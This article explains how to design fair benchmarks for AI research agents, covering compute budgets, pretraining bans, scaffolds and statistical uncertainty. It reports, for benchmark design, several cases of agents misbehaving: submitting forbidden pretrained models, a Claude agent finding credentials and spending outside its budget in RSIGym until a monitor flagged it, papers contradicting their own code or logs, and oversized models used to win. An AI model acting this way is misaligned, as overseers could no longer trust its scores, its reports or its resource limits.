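# Designing fair benchmarks for AI research agents: compute budgets, limits on pretraining, and comparison with published results

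## What these benchmarks measure and how a run works

A benchmark for AI research agents is a standardized test of how well an AI system can do machine learning research without human help. The system receives a dataset, a working but mediocre training program, and a fixed amount of hardware and time, and must train the best model it can. Every run therefore involves a large language model, which acts as the researcher, and a much smaller model that it trains. The organizers judge the large model by scoring the small one. Most of the design problems arise because the small model can score well for many reasons other than good research.

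### Training, held-out data and pretraining

Most of the models in these tests are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes how wrong the model's outputs are (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Settings that the researcher chooses beforehand, such as the number of layers or the size of each shift, are called hyperparameters.

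A large network can reach a low loss on its training examples simply by memorizing them, a failure known as overfitting, so researchers judge a model on examples it has not seen. To do this, they usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, compare designs and choose hyperparameters on the validation set, and keep the test set for a single measurement at the end. The separate test set is necessary because every choice based on a validation score fits the design a little more closely to the validation examples, and the best of a hundred validation scores is partly due to luck.

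The meaning of these names varies. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) use "validation" for the data that decided the results of a training contest. They note that other texts reserve the word for tuning data and call the rest the "test set". They also checked whether months of tuning had overfitted the contest's data by collecting 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The contest models did about as well on these as a standard network, which suggests that the engineers' tuning caused little overfitting. The risk is greater with an agent that tries dozens of variants in one sitting.

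A model can be trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the data that the benchmark's rules allow. Fine-tuning starts from weights learned in pretraining, an earlier, general stage that usually uses a very large dataset. It continues training on a smaller dataset for a specific task, sometimes with part of the network frozen. Because a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned in pretraining, it can reach a high score after minutes of further training. When a benchmark's rules ban pretrained weights, the ban applies to the model that the agent builds, not to the language model that drives the agent, which is itself pretrained.

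### The agent and its scaffold

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To do research, it needs a program called a scaffold, which shows it the state of its work, runs the command it chooses, returns the output and repeats the cycle. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, call the combination of a language model and a scaffold a research agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines scaffolding as tools such as memory, a computer interface or a web browser, plus the code that connects them to the model. The scaffolds that *PostTrainBench* (2026) covers also manage permissions and compress the record of earlier steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that accepts models from several providers.

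An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o with three scaffolds on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of runs with AIDE, a scaffold built for such competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB. Part of the gap arose because runs with the general-purpose scaffolds tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until it reached the limit of 24 hours or 500 attempts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports the same effect in another setting, where one model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid data policies with a strong one.

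### One run from start to finish

*1GC-7RC* ("One Graphic Card, Seven Research Challenges"; Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, is a small-scale example of the whole procedure. It has seven tasks, each run on a single graphics card. In the image classification task, for example, the agent must build a model that sorts small pictures into 200 categories.

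The harness, the organizers' control program, first creates an isolated folder containing the dataset, an instructions file named program.md, and two programs. The first program, prepare.py, loads the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second, train.py, is the starting baseline, a simple image network that reaches 34.3% accuracy. The harness then launches the agent with a standard prompt to read the instructions, study train.py, and write improved training scripts. The agent has 16 CPU cores, 64 GB of RAM, and one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. It may not use the internet, install packages, or leave its folder, and in six of the seven tasks it may not use pretrained weights.

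The agent has 120 minutes from launch to complete this task, including reading, planning, debugging and training. The graphics processor may sit idle while the agent thinks. Agents used this time very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 started an average of four training scripts per run, while Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, started 18. During training, the scripts save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights together with the score reached so far. The scripts must also contain a function that rebuilds the model's architecture so that the organizers can load the weights later.

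A background timer, called the watchdog, stops the agent when the budget expires, with a 30-second grace period. The harness then searches the folder for scored checkpoints and picks the best. It evaluates that checkpoint with the original prepare.py and dataset, which are stored outside the agent's workspace, so an agent can't raise its final score by tampering with its own copies. Finally, the organizers audit the logs and the files on disk and disqualify runs that broke the rules.

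### The seven tasks

The tasks use five metrics, including accuracy, the share of examples that the model labels correctly. Segmentation, the labeling of every pixel in an image, uses a finer metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true labeling assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no questions, here whether a molecule inhibits HIV. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Forecasting tasks use mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

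Bits per byte measures how well a language model predicts text. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{bpb} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i|_{\text{bytes}}}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token (the unit of text that the model reads), $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the ones before it, and $|x_i|_{\text{bytes}}$ is the token's length in bytes. A confident correct prediction costs few bits and a surprise costs many. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the measure independent of the way a model cuts up its text; otherwise an agent could change its apparent score just by changing the size of the tokens. In the Munich benchmark each token is one character and takes one byte. The corpus has 65 different characters, so blind guessing would cost $\log_2 65$, or about 6.0 bits per byte.

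| Task | Dataset | Metric | Budget | Starting baseline | Best average of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language modeling | TinyShakespeare, about 1 million characters | bits per byte (lower is better) | 40 min | 3.438 | 2.086 (Opus 4.7) |
| 2. Image classification | TinyImageNet, 100,000 training images | accuracy | 120 min | 0.343 | 0.690 (Opus 4.7) |
| 3. Segmentation | Pascal VOC 2012, 1,464 training images | mIoU | 80 min | 0.660 | 0.832 (Sonnet 4.6) |
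| 4. Graph learning | ogbg-molhiv, 41,000 molecules | AUROC | 60 min | 0.706 | 0.778 (GPT 5.5) |
| 5. Tabular prediction | Forest Cover Type, 581,000 rows | accuracy | 40 min | 0.806 | 0.972 (GPT 5.5) |
| 6. Time series forecasting | ETTh1, 17,420 hourly readings | MSE (lower is better) | 40 min | 0.384 | 0.376 (Opus 4.7) |
| 7. Text classification | AG News, 120,000 training texts | accuracy | 40 min | 0.793 | 0.932 (GPT 5.5) |

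Tasks 4 to 6 have a held-out test set. The official score on the other four comes from validation data, so the tuning problem described above applies to them. The starting baselines also need some care because each comes from a single run. On five of the tasks, that run lasted only five epochs, so some of an agent's improvement may come just from training for longer.

### What the seven agents achieved

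Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents in April 2026, using then-current models. Each agent attempted each task five times, for a total of 245 runs. The overall score is the average relative improvement over the starting baselines.

| Model | Scaffold | Average improvement | Runs with a valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 30.2% | 34 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 29.3% | 33 of 35 |
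| GPT 5.5 | Codex CLI | 28.7% | 35 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 28.1% | 34 of 35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenCode | 23.3% | 35 of 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 19.0% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode | 18.8% | 33 of 35 |

The top four agents are within about two percentage points of each other, and no agent led on every task. Some agents did worse than the program they started from. In time series forecasting, three of the seven agents finished with a slightly worse average than the starting baseline, a simple linear method that is hard to improve on. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen also fell below the baseline in segmentation. Kampa and colleagues include published scores for six tasks, but only for orientation, because those scores were obtained under different conditions.

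Running more experiments did not by itself improve results. Qwen launched the most training scripts, with 36 in one attempt at the molecule task, but all 36 used the same basic architecture. Opus 4.7 launched few scripts but tried several architectures, then concentrated on what worked. GPT 5.5 often trained a handful of small models side by side, blended their predictions and stopped with about half of its time unused.

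Six runs produced no valid score. In three, the agent trained a working model but saved it after a speed optimization that renamed the weights, so the locked evaluator could not load the file. Two Qwen runs failed because of errors in the agent's own code, and in one run Opus 4.7 refused to do the task. An unloadable file counts against the agent just as a bad model would. This is defensible because the instructions specified the format and other agents used the same optimization without trouble.

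### Where the format comes from

These benchmarks began as timed contests among people. In DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers ran from November 2017 to April 2018, entrants competed to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as fast as possible. Later submissions cut the best time from under 30 minutes to under 3. Since June 2024, volunteers have done the same with a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun. Zhao and colleagues report that the volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3 in under a year. AI systems have since joined in, and *Aster* (2026) describes one that lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

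Tests for agents followed. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) has 13 tasks, on which the best agent of the time succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average. In MLE-bench, agents had 24 hours and one GPU for each of 75 Kaggle competitions, and the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of them. RE-Bench added seven open-ended tasks from AI research and development, with an eight-hour limit. These results are only of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

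The Munich benchmark is modeled most directly on *autoresearch*, a small repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The agent edits one training file, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change only if bits per byte improved, and then repeats (Karpathy, 2026). That allows about 12 experiments an hour. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Some critics saw little in it beyond AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically over model designs. Karpathy replied that a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful than those searches. Kampa and colleagues kept the loop and the file names but moved the time limit from the single experiment to the agent's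 whole session. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a later and larger benchmark with eight A100s per run, also starts its clock when the agent launches.

### What "fair" means

A comparison between agents is fair when differences in their scores come from the agents and not from the conditions they worked under. Which conditions must match depends on what is being compared. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) wanted to compare hardware and software systems, and found that DAWNBench gave entrants too much freedom for that. The "closed" division of their own contest therefore requires every entrant to train a mathematically equivalent model, while the hardware varies. A benchmark for research agents needs to do the reverse, fixing the hardware and letting the agents choose the model, because that choice is the skill being tested.

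Notes left over from an earlier run can affect a new one, and they are easy to overlook. In *Training a language model from scratch with e-INFRA AI agents*, Terézia Slanináková (2026) describes running Karpathy's program on Czech research infrastructure and at one point having to restart from the beginning. The scaffold had kept a memory file with good hyperparameters from the earlier run, so the new run improved much faster. Anyone who compared the two runs without knowing about the file would have wrongly attributed the faster improvement to better research.

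Equal conditions remove systematic advantages, but scores still vary by chance because training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. Repeated runs are needed to average out this variation, which is why Mattson and colleagues require five or ten per task. *AutoResearch-RL* states that, with a fixed time budget and identical hardware, the order of two scores reflects "a genuine capability difference", but that is too strong a claim for any single pair of runs.

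An agent's score may depend on its scaffold as well as its model. The three Claude models in the Munich benchmark all ran in Claude Code, so differences among them can fairly be attributed to the models. But the three models with the lowest overall scores were the only ones that ran in OpenCode. Kampa and colleagues attribute the gap to poor judgment about when to use modern architectures. They may well be right, but their experiment cannot separate the models' judgment from the effect of the scaffold. That would require running one of the stronger models in OpenCode, or one of the weaker ones outside it.

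## Why designers restrict compute and pretraining

The Munich benchmark bans pretrained weights in six of its seven tasks and gives agents two hours at most. Other benchmarks let agents download models, search the web and work for days. Either set of rules can be right, depending on what the organizers want the score to show, so the first step in designing a benchmark is to write that down.

### Three claims and the rules they need

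*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the ability of interest. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. The review recommends defining the phenomenon precisely, including what it excludes, and measuring only that phenomenon. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that authors state how they intend a score to be interpreted and used before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

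"Research ability" is open to dispute in the same way. People use the phrase for at least three claims.

One claim a benchmark can test is that the agent knows how to train models. Given data and a computer, it can choose a suitable architecture, loss function and optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) and make them work together. Recalling a standard recipe counts as success, since knowing such recipes is a large part of the skill, but submitting someone else's trained model does not. The designer therefore bans outside weights, cuts off the internet and fixes the hardware and time, but leaves the choice of model open. Kampa and colleagues make this claim for the Munich benchmark, where they want agents to show "genuine knowledge" of architectures, losses, optimizers and training dynamics.

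An employer may care only about how good the agent's result is, in which case downloads, web searches and extra hours are all legitimate. The designer then needs to forbid only what would invalidate the result, such as training on the test data, and should report what each run cost. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this position with a benchmark that has no time limit.

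Testing the claim that an agent invents methods requires much narrower rules, because a remembered recipe, a larger model or careful tuning can each raise the score without any new method. The designer has to hold everything fixed except the component under study, include the best known methods as baselines so that recalling one gives no advantage, and check that the improvement holds in more than one setting. Pretrained weights matter less here, because a new fine-tuning method can start from a pretrained model as long as every rival method starts from the same one. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks designed around this claim.

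| Claim | Outside weights and internet | Compute | What the agent may change | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how to train models | None | Fixed and equal | The whole training program | Kampa and colleagues |
| Gets the best result by any means | Open, except for test answers | As much as the work needs, with costs reported | Almost anything | Lee and colleagues |
| Invents methods | No web search; the same starting weights for every method | Fixed, with a cap on model size | Only the component under study | Lyu and colleagues |

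Organizers who want to support two claims can run two tracks. Besides its closed division, the hardware contest run by Mattson and colleagues had an open one. Entrants in the open division had to keep the dataset and the quality measure but could change the model and the training method. But according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which describes a sister contest, open entries are generally not directly comparable with each other or with closed ones. *RSIGym* (2026) has separate tracks for research agents that improve another AI system. The agent may change only the training data in one track and only the scaffold around a fixed model in another. In the main track, it may change the training data, the scaffold and the training settings.

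### Downloaded weights hide the agent's contribution

The argument for banning pretrained weights is that most of a pretrained model's quality comes from work other people did before the run, and readers cannot tell from the final score how much the agent contributed.

*PostTrainBench* shows how much an agent can gain by submitting an already fine-tuned model. Its agents have ten hours on one H100, a data-center GPU, to fine-tune a small base model (a pretrained language model that has not yet learned to follow instructions) for one of seven tests. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the instruction-tuned versions published by the base models' developers averaged 51.1%. An agent could therefore have more than doubled the best score by downloading and submitting these versions, and some agents did submit them. The organizers forbid this and give any run they catch the score of the untouched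 base model.

Practitioners, however, routinely use pretrained weights. In RARE25, a contest in detecting early signs of cancer in the esophagus, the winning team combined two pretrained image networks, and the organizers noted a clear trend toward large-scale pretraining. For a working engineer, insisting on random weights would often be a mistake. A benchmark that bans pretrained weights may therefore rank agents by a skill that few employers need.

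This is a good objection, but organizers can also make the agent's contribution visible by giving every agent the same pretrained weights. *PostTrainBench* does this, and so does the Munich benchmark in its segmentation task, where Kampa and colleagues judged that 80 minutes was too short to train a competitive model from scratch. To avoid hidden contributions, all agents only need to start from the same known point, and random weights are the simplest choice.

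Training from scratch still has two advantages. The agent must design the architecture itself, whereas a supplied model largely determines it. Researchers also sometimes have to train from scratch in practice. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* that some fields may have no large dataset to pretrain on. A designer who is not interested in architecture has little reason to prefer a ban on pretraining to shared weights.

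### Equal resources make differences attributable

More compute usually produces a better model, so a gap between two agents' scores means little unless both had the same resources. Designers can also keep the rest of the agents' setup the same. In *FML-bench* (2026), all agents use the same code for editing files, running experiments and keeping test data separate, so that differences in score reflect their research strategies.

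*RSIBench-Data* (2026) isolates one skill, preparing training data. It pairs four agents with six target tests and fixes the model to be trained, the training interface and the budget. Agents could still adjust some approved training settings along with the data, so the paper describes the scores as a measure of data research through that interface, not of the data alone.

Equal limits can still favor some agents over others. A limit on clock time hurts an agent that thinks for long stretches before it acts. *FML-bench* instead limits steps, where a step is one run of the validation command, so time spent thinking doesn't count against an agent. The choice of rule could change the ranking. The length of the budget could too, since an agent that is behind after two hours might be ahead after a week. It is best to state the budget in the claim, as in "agent A trained better models than agent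 B in two hours on one A100." The experiment can support that claim, but not a general one about research ability.

### A benchmark with no time limit

Lee and colleagues do not require equal time. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, carries out the experiments and writes the new paper. No reference answer exists, so an AI judge checks the result against the conditions. The work must be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who proposed the follow-up.

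Lee and colleagues chose the hardware in consultation with the scientists. Six problems came with eight H200 GPUs and the other nine with a single 16-core processor. Agents worked until they decided to stop, and the organizers then restarted them up to five times to review their own work. Agents had internet access because, as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published the answers. *NatureBench* (2026) turns web search off because its 90 tasks ask agents to match results from papers in Nature-family journals. It also gives every task the same four-hour limit.

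Nine agents produced 135 papers for *Into the Unknown*, working for 14 hours on average. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper did not match the code or the numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it also judged the papers, which may have helped it. A single missed condition meant failure. If 90% of the conditions had been enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers would have met the scientists' standard for the research itself.

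Longer runs were not associated with better work. Lee and colleagues compared run time with the share of the scientists' conditions that a paper met, using Somers' D, which ranges from −1 (the longer run always does worse) to 1 (it always does better). Slower agents tended to do worse than faster ones on the same problem (D = −0.32), and a given agent did no better on the problems where it worked longer (D = −0.06, indistinguishable from zero). But hard problems probably take longer, so these figures cannot show how much an agent would have gained from another day on the same problem.

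Unequal time does little harm while every agent fails, because the benchmark is then only used to find out whether any current agent can do the task. Once some agents succeed, readers will want to know whether the winner was better or just used more time, and they cannot determine this from a benchmark without limits.

### Small budgets let more people run the test

A result is weak evidence if nobody else has the compute to repeat it, and few university groups have a large cluster. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks that need eight H100s and limits its own tasks to one GPU and 24 hours.

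Benchmarks differ widely in how much compute they need. Five attempts at all seven Munich tasks take at most 35 A100-hours per agent. A single pass through the 28 combinations of model and test in *PostTrainBench* takes up to 280 H100-hours, or about $840 at the rental prices the paper assumes. Lyu and colleagues report that their full set of tasks needs 704.7 H100-hours, and they made a 30-task version that needs 99.2. But a GPU limit controls only part of the cost. In *PostTrainBench*, the charges for the language model that drives the agent ranged from under $35 to about $910, so the most expensive agent cost more than the GPUs.

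Some research questions need more compute than a small test allows. *No Second Run* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter language model over three months. Such a run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can do only one. Small differences between methods in small experiments can become large at full scale, so small experiments cannot answer every question about large runs. Much of the agents' work in that project was tracing faults through months of records, a skill that an agent has no chance to show in a two-hour task. One fault, an uneven load inside the model, came from a software change that interacted with the optimizer settings.

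Small budgets can also favor familiar methods. In the Munich language modeling task, Qwen's modern 24-layer network at best matched an 8-layer one by Kimi K2.6. Several of the stronger agents kept to an older design and tuned it carefully. Kampa and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned classical model beats a modern one that lacks the compute it needs. Choosing the older design makes sense under a 40-minute limit, but it might lose under a one-week limit.

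As a partial remedy, Lyu and colleagues shrink an experiment only to a size at which the known methods still rank in their published order. This filters out plainly misleading small experiments, but it may still be unfair to a new method whose advantage appears only at scale, because the check uses only existing methods.

There is also some evidence that agents do not use long budgets for bold ideas. In *ResearchGym*, a GPT-5 agent stopped improving after about nine hours. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of more recent agents fine-tuned a model for four days. The score reached 60 on the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three. In the last two days, the gains came from merging the team's models and training them on their own outputs, with no new training data. Given a longer limit, these agents would mostly have refined their existing work. A better agent might use the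 time differently, so designers should repeat these tests as agents improve.

### Short runs leave room for repeats

Suppose the organizers can spend $B$ GPU-hours per agent on a task and each run takes $t$ hours. They can afford $n = B/t$ runs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs, the standard error of the average, which measures its uncertainty, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{t}{B}}$$

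Cutting each run from eight hours to two allows four times as many runs with the same total compute, which halves the uncertainty if the shorter runs are no noisier than the long ones.

Scores can vary widely between runs. Because of the cost, *PostTrainBench* ran its tests three times only for the leading agents in their own scaffolds. On a test of function calling (producing correctly formed commands for other software), GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Those figures would fit one run near 90% and two near 1.5%, the score of the base models before fine-tuning. Any one of these runs alone would have given a badly wrong impression of the agent. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

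Repeating runs makes a score more precise but not more relevant. If short runs mainly measure careful engineering, the average of a hundred short runs will too.

### Do tight limits reward engineering over ideas?

From 2020 to 2023, the VIPriors workshops ran computer vision contests that asked people to train models on small datasets, for example with only 50 images for each of 1,000 categories. The organizers banned pretrained weights "to encourage new and creative ideas" (Lengyel, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2022, *VIPriors 2*). They hoped that entrants would build knowledge about images into their models to make up for the missing data.

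Few entrants did so successfully. Bruintjes and colleagues found that the best entries relied mostly on ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, and on data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. They speculate that this is because inventing a method is harder than adding another model from a software library. The rules also made adding models easy, since they restricted the data but let entrants use their own hardware and combine as many models as they liked. Without pretraining, a larger ensemble was the next easiest way to improve a score.

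The Munich results follow a similar pattern. When Kampa and colleagues compared the best run of each agent, GPT 5.5 won four of the seven tasks, each time by blending several models. Sonnet 4.6 won the segmentation task by averaging predictions over mirrored copies of each image. These techniques are useful, and they are good evidence that an agent can train models but poor evidence that it can invent methods.

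Lyu and colleagues tried to close such routes one at a time. The agent may edit only the component under study, such as an optimizer or a block of the network. Hyperparameters that all methods share, such as the number of epochs, stay within protected ranges. The evaluator rejects models above a size limit. Each task includes at least three strong human methods and tests the agent's method in at least three settings. The results are combined so that a good result in one setting cannot make up for failure in another. When the researchers removed the size limit on some tasks, average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents beat the best human method simply by submitting a larger model.

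The best of five agents scored 36.0, while the best human methods averaged 42.6 on the same scale. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the gap is out of date, and the comparisons between rules are more useful to a designer. When Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements instead of new methods, the weaker agents scored higher, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same. Letting agents edit more of the code did not help, because they often made irrelevant changes that worsened their results.

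In another experiment, agents could divide part of their compute among training runs of different sizes, much as a human researcher would. Four of the five agents did worse than under the fixed schedule. So the limits were not preventing these agents from finding better ideas.

The narrow rules exclude some inventions. Lyu and colleagues make the editable part of each program just large enough to implement every strong method already known for the problem. An agent whose idea needed both a new kind of training data and a new optimizer could not submit it.

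## Setting the compute budget

A compute budget consists of a unit, a size, and a rule about which activities count against it. Organizers usually advertise the unit and the size, as in "two hours on one A100" or "$500 per run". The rule gets less attention, although it can determine how much training an agent completes.

### What each unit equalizes

The most common unit is wall-clock time on named hardware, with every agent getting the same machine for the same number of minutes. The organizers should specify the whole machine, since a slow processor can leave the GPU waiting for data. Kampa and colleagues therefore name the processor, an AMD EPYC 7742, as well as the GPU. Agents with the same time limit can still use different amounts of computation, because one may keep the GPU busy while another leaves it idle. That difference is fair if the benchmark is meant to reward good use of the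 machine. An agent can cheat by sending work to a computer outside the test, so the organizers also need to control network access. The same time limit allows more computation on newer hardware, since an H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100.

A budget in GPU-hours lets an agent choose between using a few GPUs for a long time and many for a short time. Eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for 24 hours both use 24 GPU-hours. This suits a cloud service where agents rent GPUs only when they need them, because time spent thinking doesn't count against the budget. On a reserved machine, a GPU-hour budget adds little to a time limit. The eight A100s in *VibeTraining-Bench* come to 128 GPU-hours in a 16-hour task whether or not the agent uses them. GPU-hours also don't include CPU time, so an agent can prepare data or train small models on CPUs without using its budget, unless the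 organizers limit CPU time as well.

A limit in FLOPs does not depend on the hardware, so groups with different machines can run the same test. However, it does not reward an agent for speeding up its program, since a faster program does the same arithmetic in less time. The larger problem is that organizers normally estimate FLOPs from the number of parameters and training tokens, and an agent can design a model that does more arithmetic than estimated, for instance by applying the same weights several times to each token. Counting the operations as they happen prevents this but makes the test more complicated.

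Training steps, or weight updates, are easy to count on any machine, but the compute used per step can vary. An agent can stay within a step limit while doubling the batch size, so that each update uses twice as many examples, or making the model ten times larger. A limit on training tokens accounts for larger batches but not larger models. Both units therefore work best in narrow tasks where the organizers also cap model size.

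*FML-bench* limits each agent to 100 validation runs, or steps, so all agents receive feedback equally often and have the same number of chances to overfit the validation data. The runs can still differ in size, so an agent gains by making each one as large as the rules allow, or by packing several variants into one command and reporting only the best. The benchmark uses tasks in which one validation run finishes within 40 minutes on one GPU, so 100 steps take at most about 67 hours. A run that times out still counts as a step.

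*AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 research tasks that Bespoke Labs published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours and lets them submit as often as they like. They see a validation score after each submission. Models that submitted more often did not do better (the correlation across models was −0.26), so unlimited submissions gave no obvious advantage in this test. However, a count of submissions misses any checks that an agent runs on its own.

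Organizers can also limit the tokens that the research agent's own language model reads and writes. The same limit can still allow different amounts of text and spending, because models split text into tokens of different lengths and providers charge different prices. An agent can also save tokens by writing a script that tries hundreds of settings, so a token limit should be paired with a compute limit. Token use was a poor guide to quality in *VibeTraining-Bench*, where Kimi K3 had the best average score with about 173,000 generated tokens per run and four of the other five agents used more.

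A budget in dollars can cover everything an agent might buy, including GPU time, data and answers from other language models. The agent has to decide what is worth paying for, as the head of a laboratory does. *RSIGym* gives each run $500 for services such as training, evaluation and queries to another model. Each service checks the remaining balance before it runs and reports the cost afterwards, and a training job stops if the money runs out. However, prices change, so $500 will buy a different amount of compute in two years. Organizers who want results to stay comparable should publish their price list and keep charging those prices. A spending limit also doesn't control how long a run takes, since an agent can finish early by running many jobs in parallel.

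No single budget unit closes every loophole, so it makes sense to choose the one that fits the claim and cap the others loosely. Induction Labs does this in FrontierML, which combines a spending limit with a 12-hour session, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

### Thinking time

Agents spend part of every run waiting for their own language model to generate text, and the organizers must decide whether this time counts toward the time limit. *VibeTraining-Bench* and the Munich benchmark both count it.

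One argument for this rule is that quick decisions are useful in real research, and a well-organized agent can plan its next experiment while the current one trains. A drawback is that response speed depends partly on the provider's servers. Suppose the GPU sits idle for ten minutes of a 40-minute run while the agent waits for its language model. If the provider doubled its speed, the agent would get 35 minutes of training time instead of 30, or 17% more, with the same model and the same decisions.

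Stopping the clock while the model thinks creates a different problem, because an agent could start a long training job and then think until the job finishes. The clock can safely stop only when no training or evaluation is running. *FML-bench* and *RSIGym* avoid the issue by counting experiments and purchases instead of time. Benchmarks with a time limit can log the duration of every model call, so that readers can see whether slow responses might explain a low score.

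### Who pays for the agent's tokens

*PostTrainBench* showed that the language model driving the agent can cost more than the GPUs. If its tokens came out of the same budget, an agent with an expensive model would have less left for experiments, and its score would reflect the model's price as well as the agent's skill. *RSIGym* therefore bills the agent's own tokens separately. Separate billing suits a benchmark of research ability, but a company choosing an agent needs to know the total cost. Organizers should therefore publish the token bill even when it does not count against the limit.

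Separate billing can let an agent spend outside the compute budget, as happened in one *RSIGym* run. Claude Opus 5 listed the settings of its container and found the credentials for its own language model. It then sent requests to about 14 models, using scripts that compared its remaining balance before and after each request. The balance did not change, which confirmed that these requests bypassed the $500 budget. A monitoring agent reported the behavior, and the researchers stopped the run after Claude had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. Claude could have used the same channel to produce training data without limit. An agent should be able to use resources excluded from the budget only for their intended purpose.

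### Evaluation time

Tests during the run and the final test need different rules. Agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* may request validation as often as they like, but the time it takes counts against their budget, so deciding how much to test is part of the research problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, checked several of its candidates on only 30 of the 150 validation tasks for software repair, which is faster but gives noisier results. Waiting for training, submitting models and having them graded took 35% to 95% of the elapsed time in the runs with usable records. When validation is slow, excluding its time would enlarge the budget considerably.

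The final test should not count toward the compute budget, because it happens after the agent has finished. But excluding it encourages agents to submit models that need a lot of compute to run. *RSIGym* counts the final evaluation separately, and several agents submitted systems that answer each mathematics or science question many times and combine the answers. That can be good engineering, but it moves some of the computation outside the agent's budget. A limit on the time or computation per test example prevents this.

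| Benchmark | Main limit | Agent's thinking time | Agent's own tokens | Validation during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampa and colleagues | 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 | Counts | No limit | Time counts |
| *VibeTraining-Bench* | 16 or 24 hours on eight A100s | Counts | No limit, but reported | Time counts |
| Bespoke Labs | 24 hours | Counts | At most 32,000 output tokens per turn | Any number of submissions |
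| *FML-bench* | 100 validation runs | Free | No limit, but reported | Is the unit |
| *RSIGym* | $500 | Free | Billed separately | Paid from the budget |

The instructions should also tell agents to reserve time for converting, validating and saving their final model, as the prompt in *VibeTraining-Bench* does. Otherwise, an agent can lose a good result at the last minute, and its score will be a poor measure of its research.

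### Converting GPU time into FLOPs

Budgets in different units are hard to compare until someone converts them. For a budget in GPU time, the total compute is

$$C = G \cdot t \cdot P \cdot u$$

where $G$ is the number of GPUs, $t$ is the time in seconds, $P$ is the peak speed of one GPU in FLOPs per second, and $u$ is the fraction of that peak that the training program reaches. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, $P$ is about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ for an A100 and $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ for an H100. The examples below assume $u = 0.4$, which is a good result for a well-tuned program.

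Forty minutes on one A100 then gives

$$C = 1 \times 2{,}400 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 3 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

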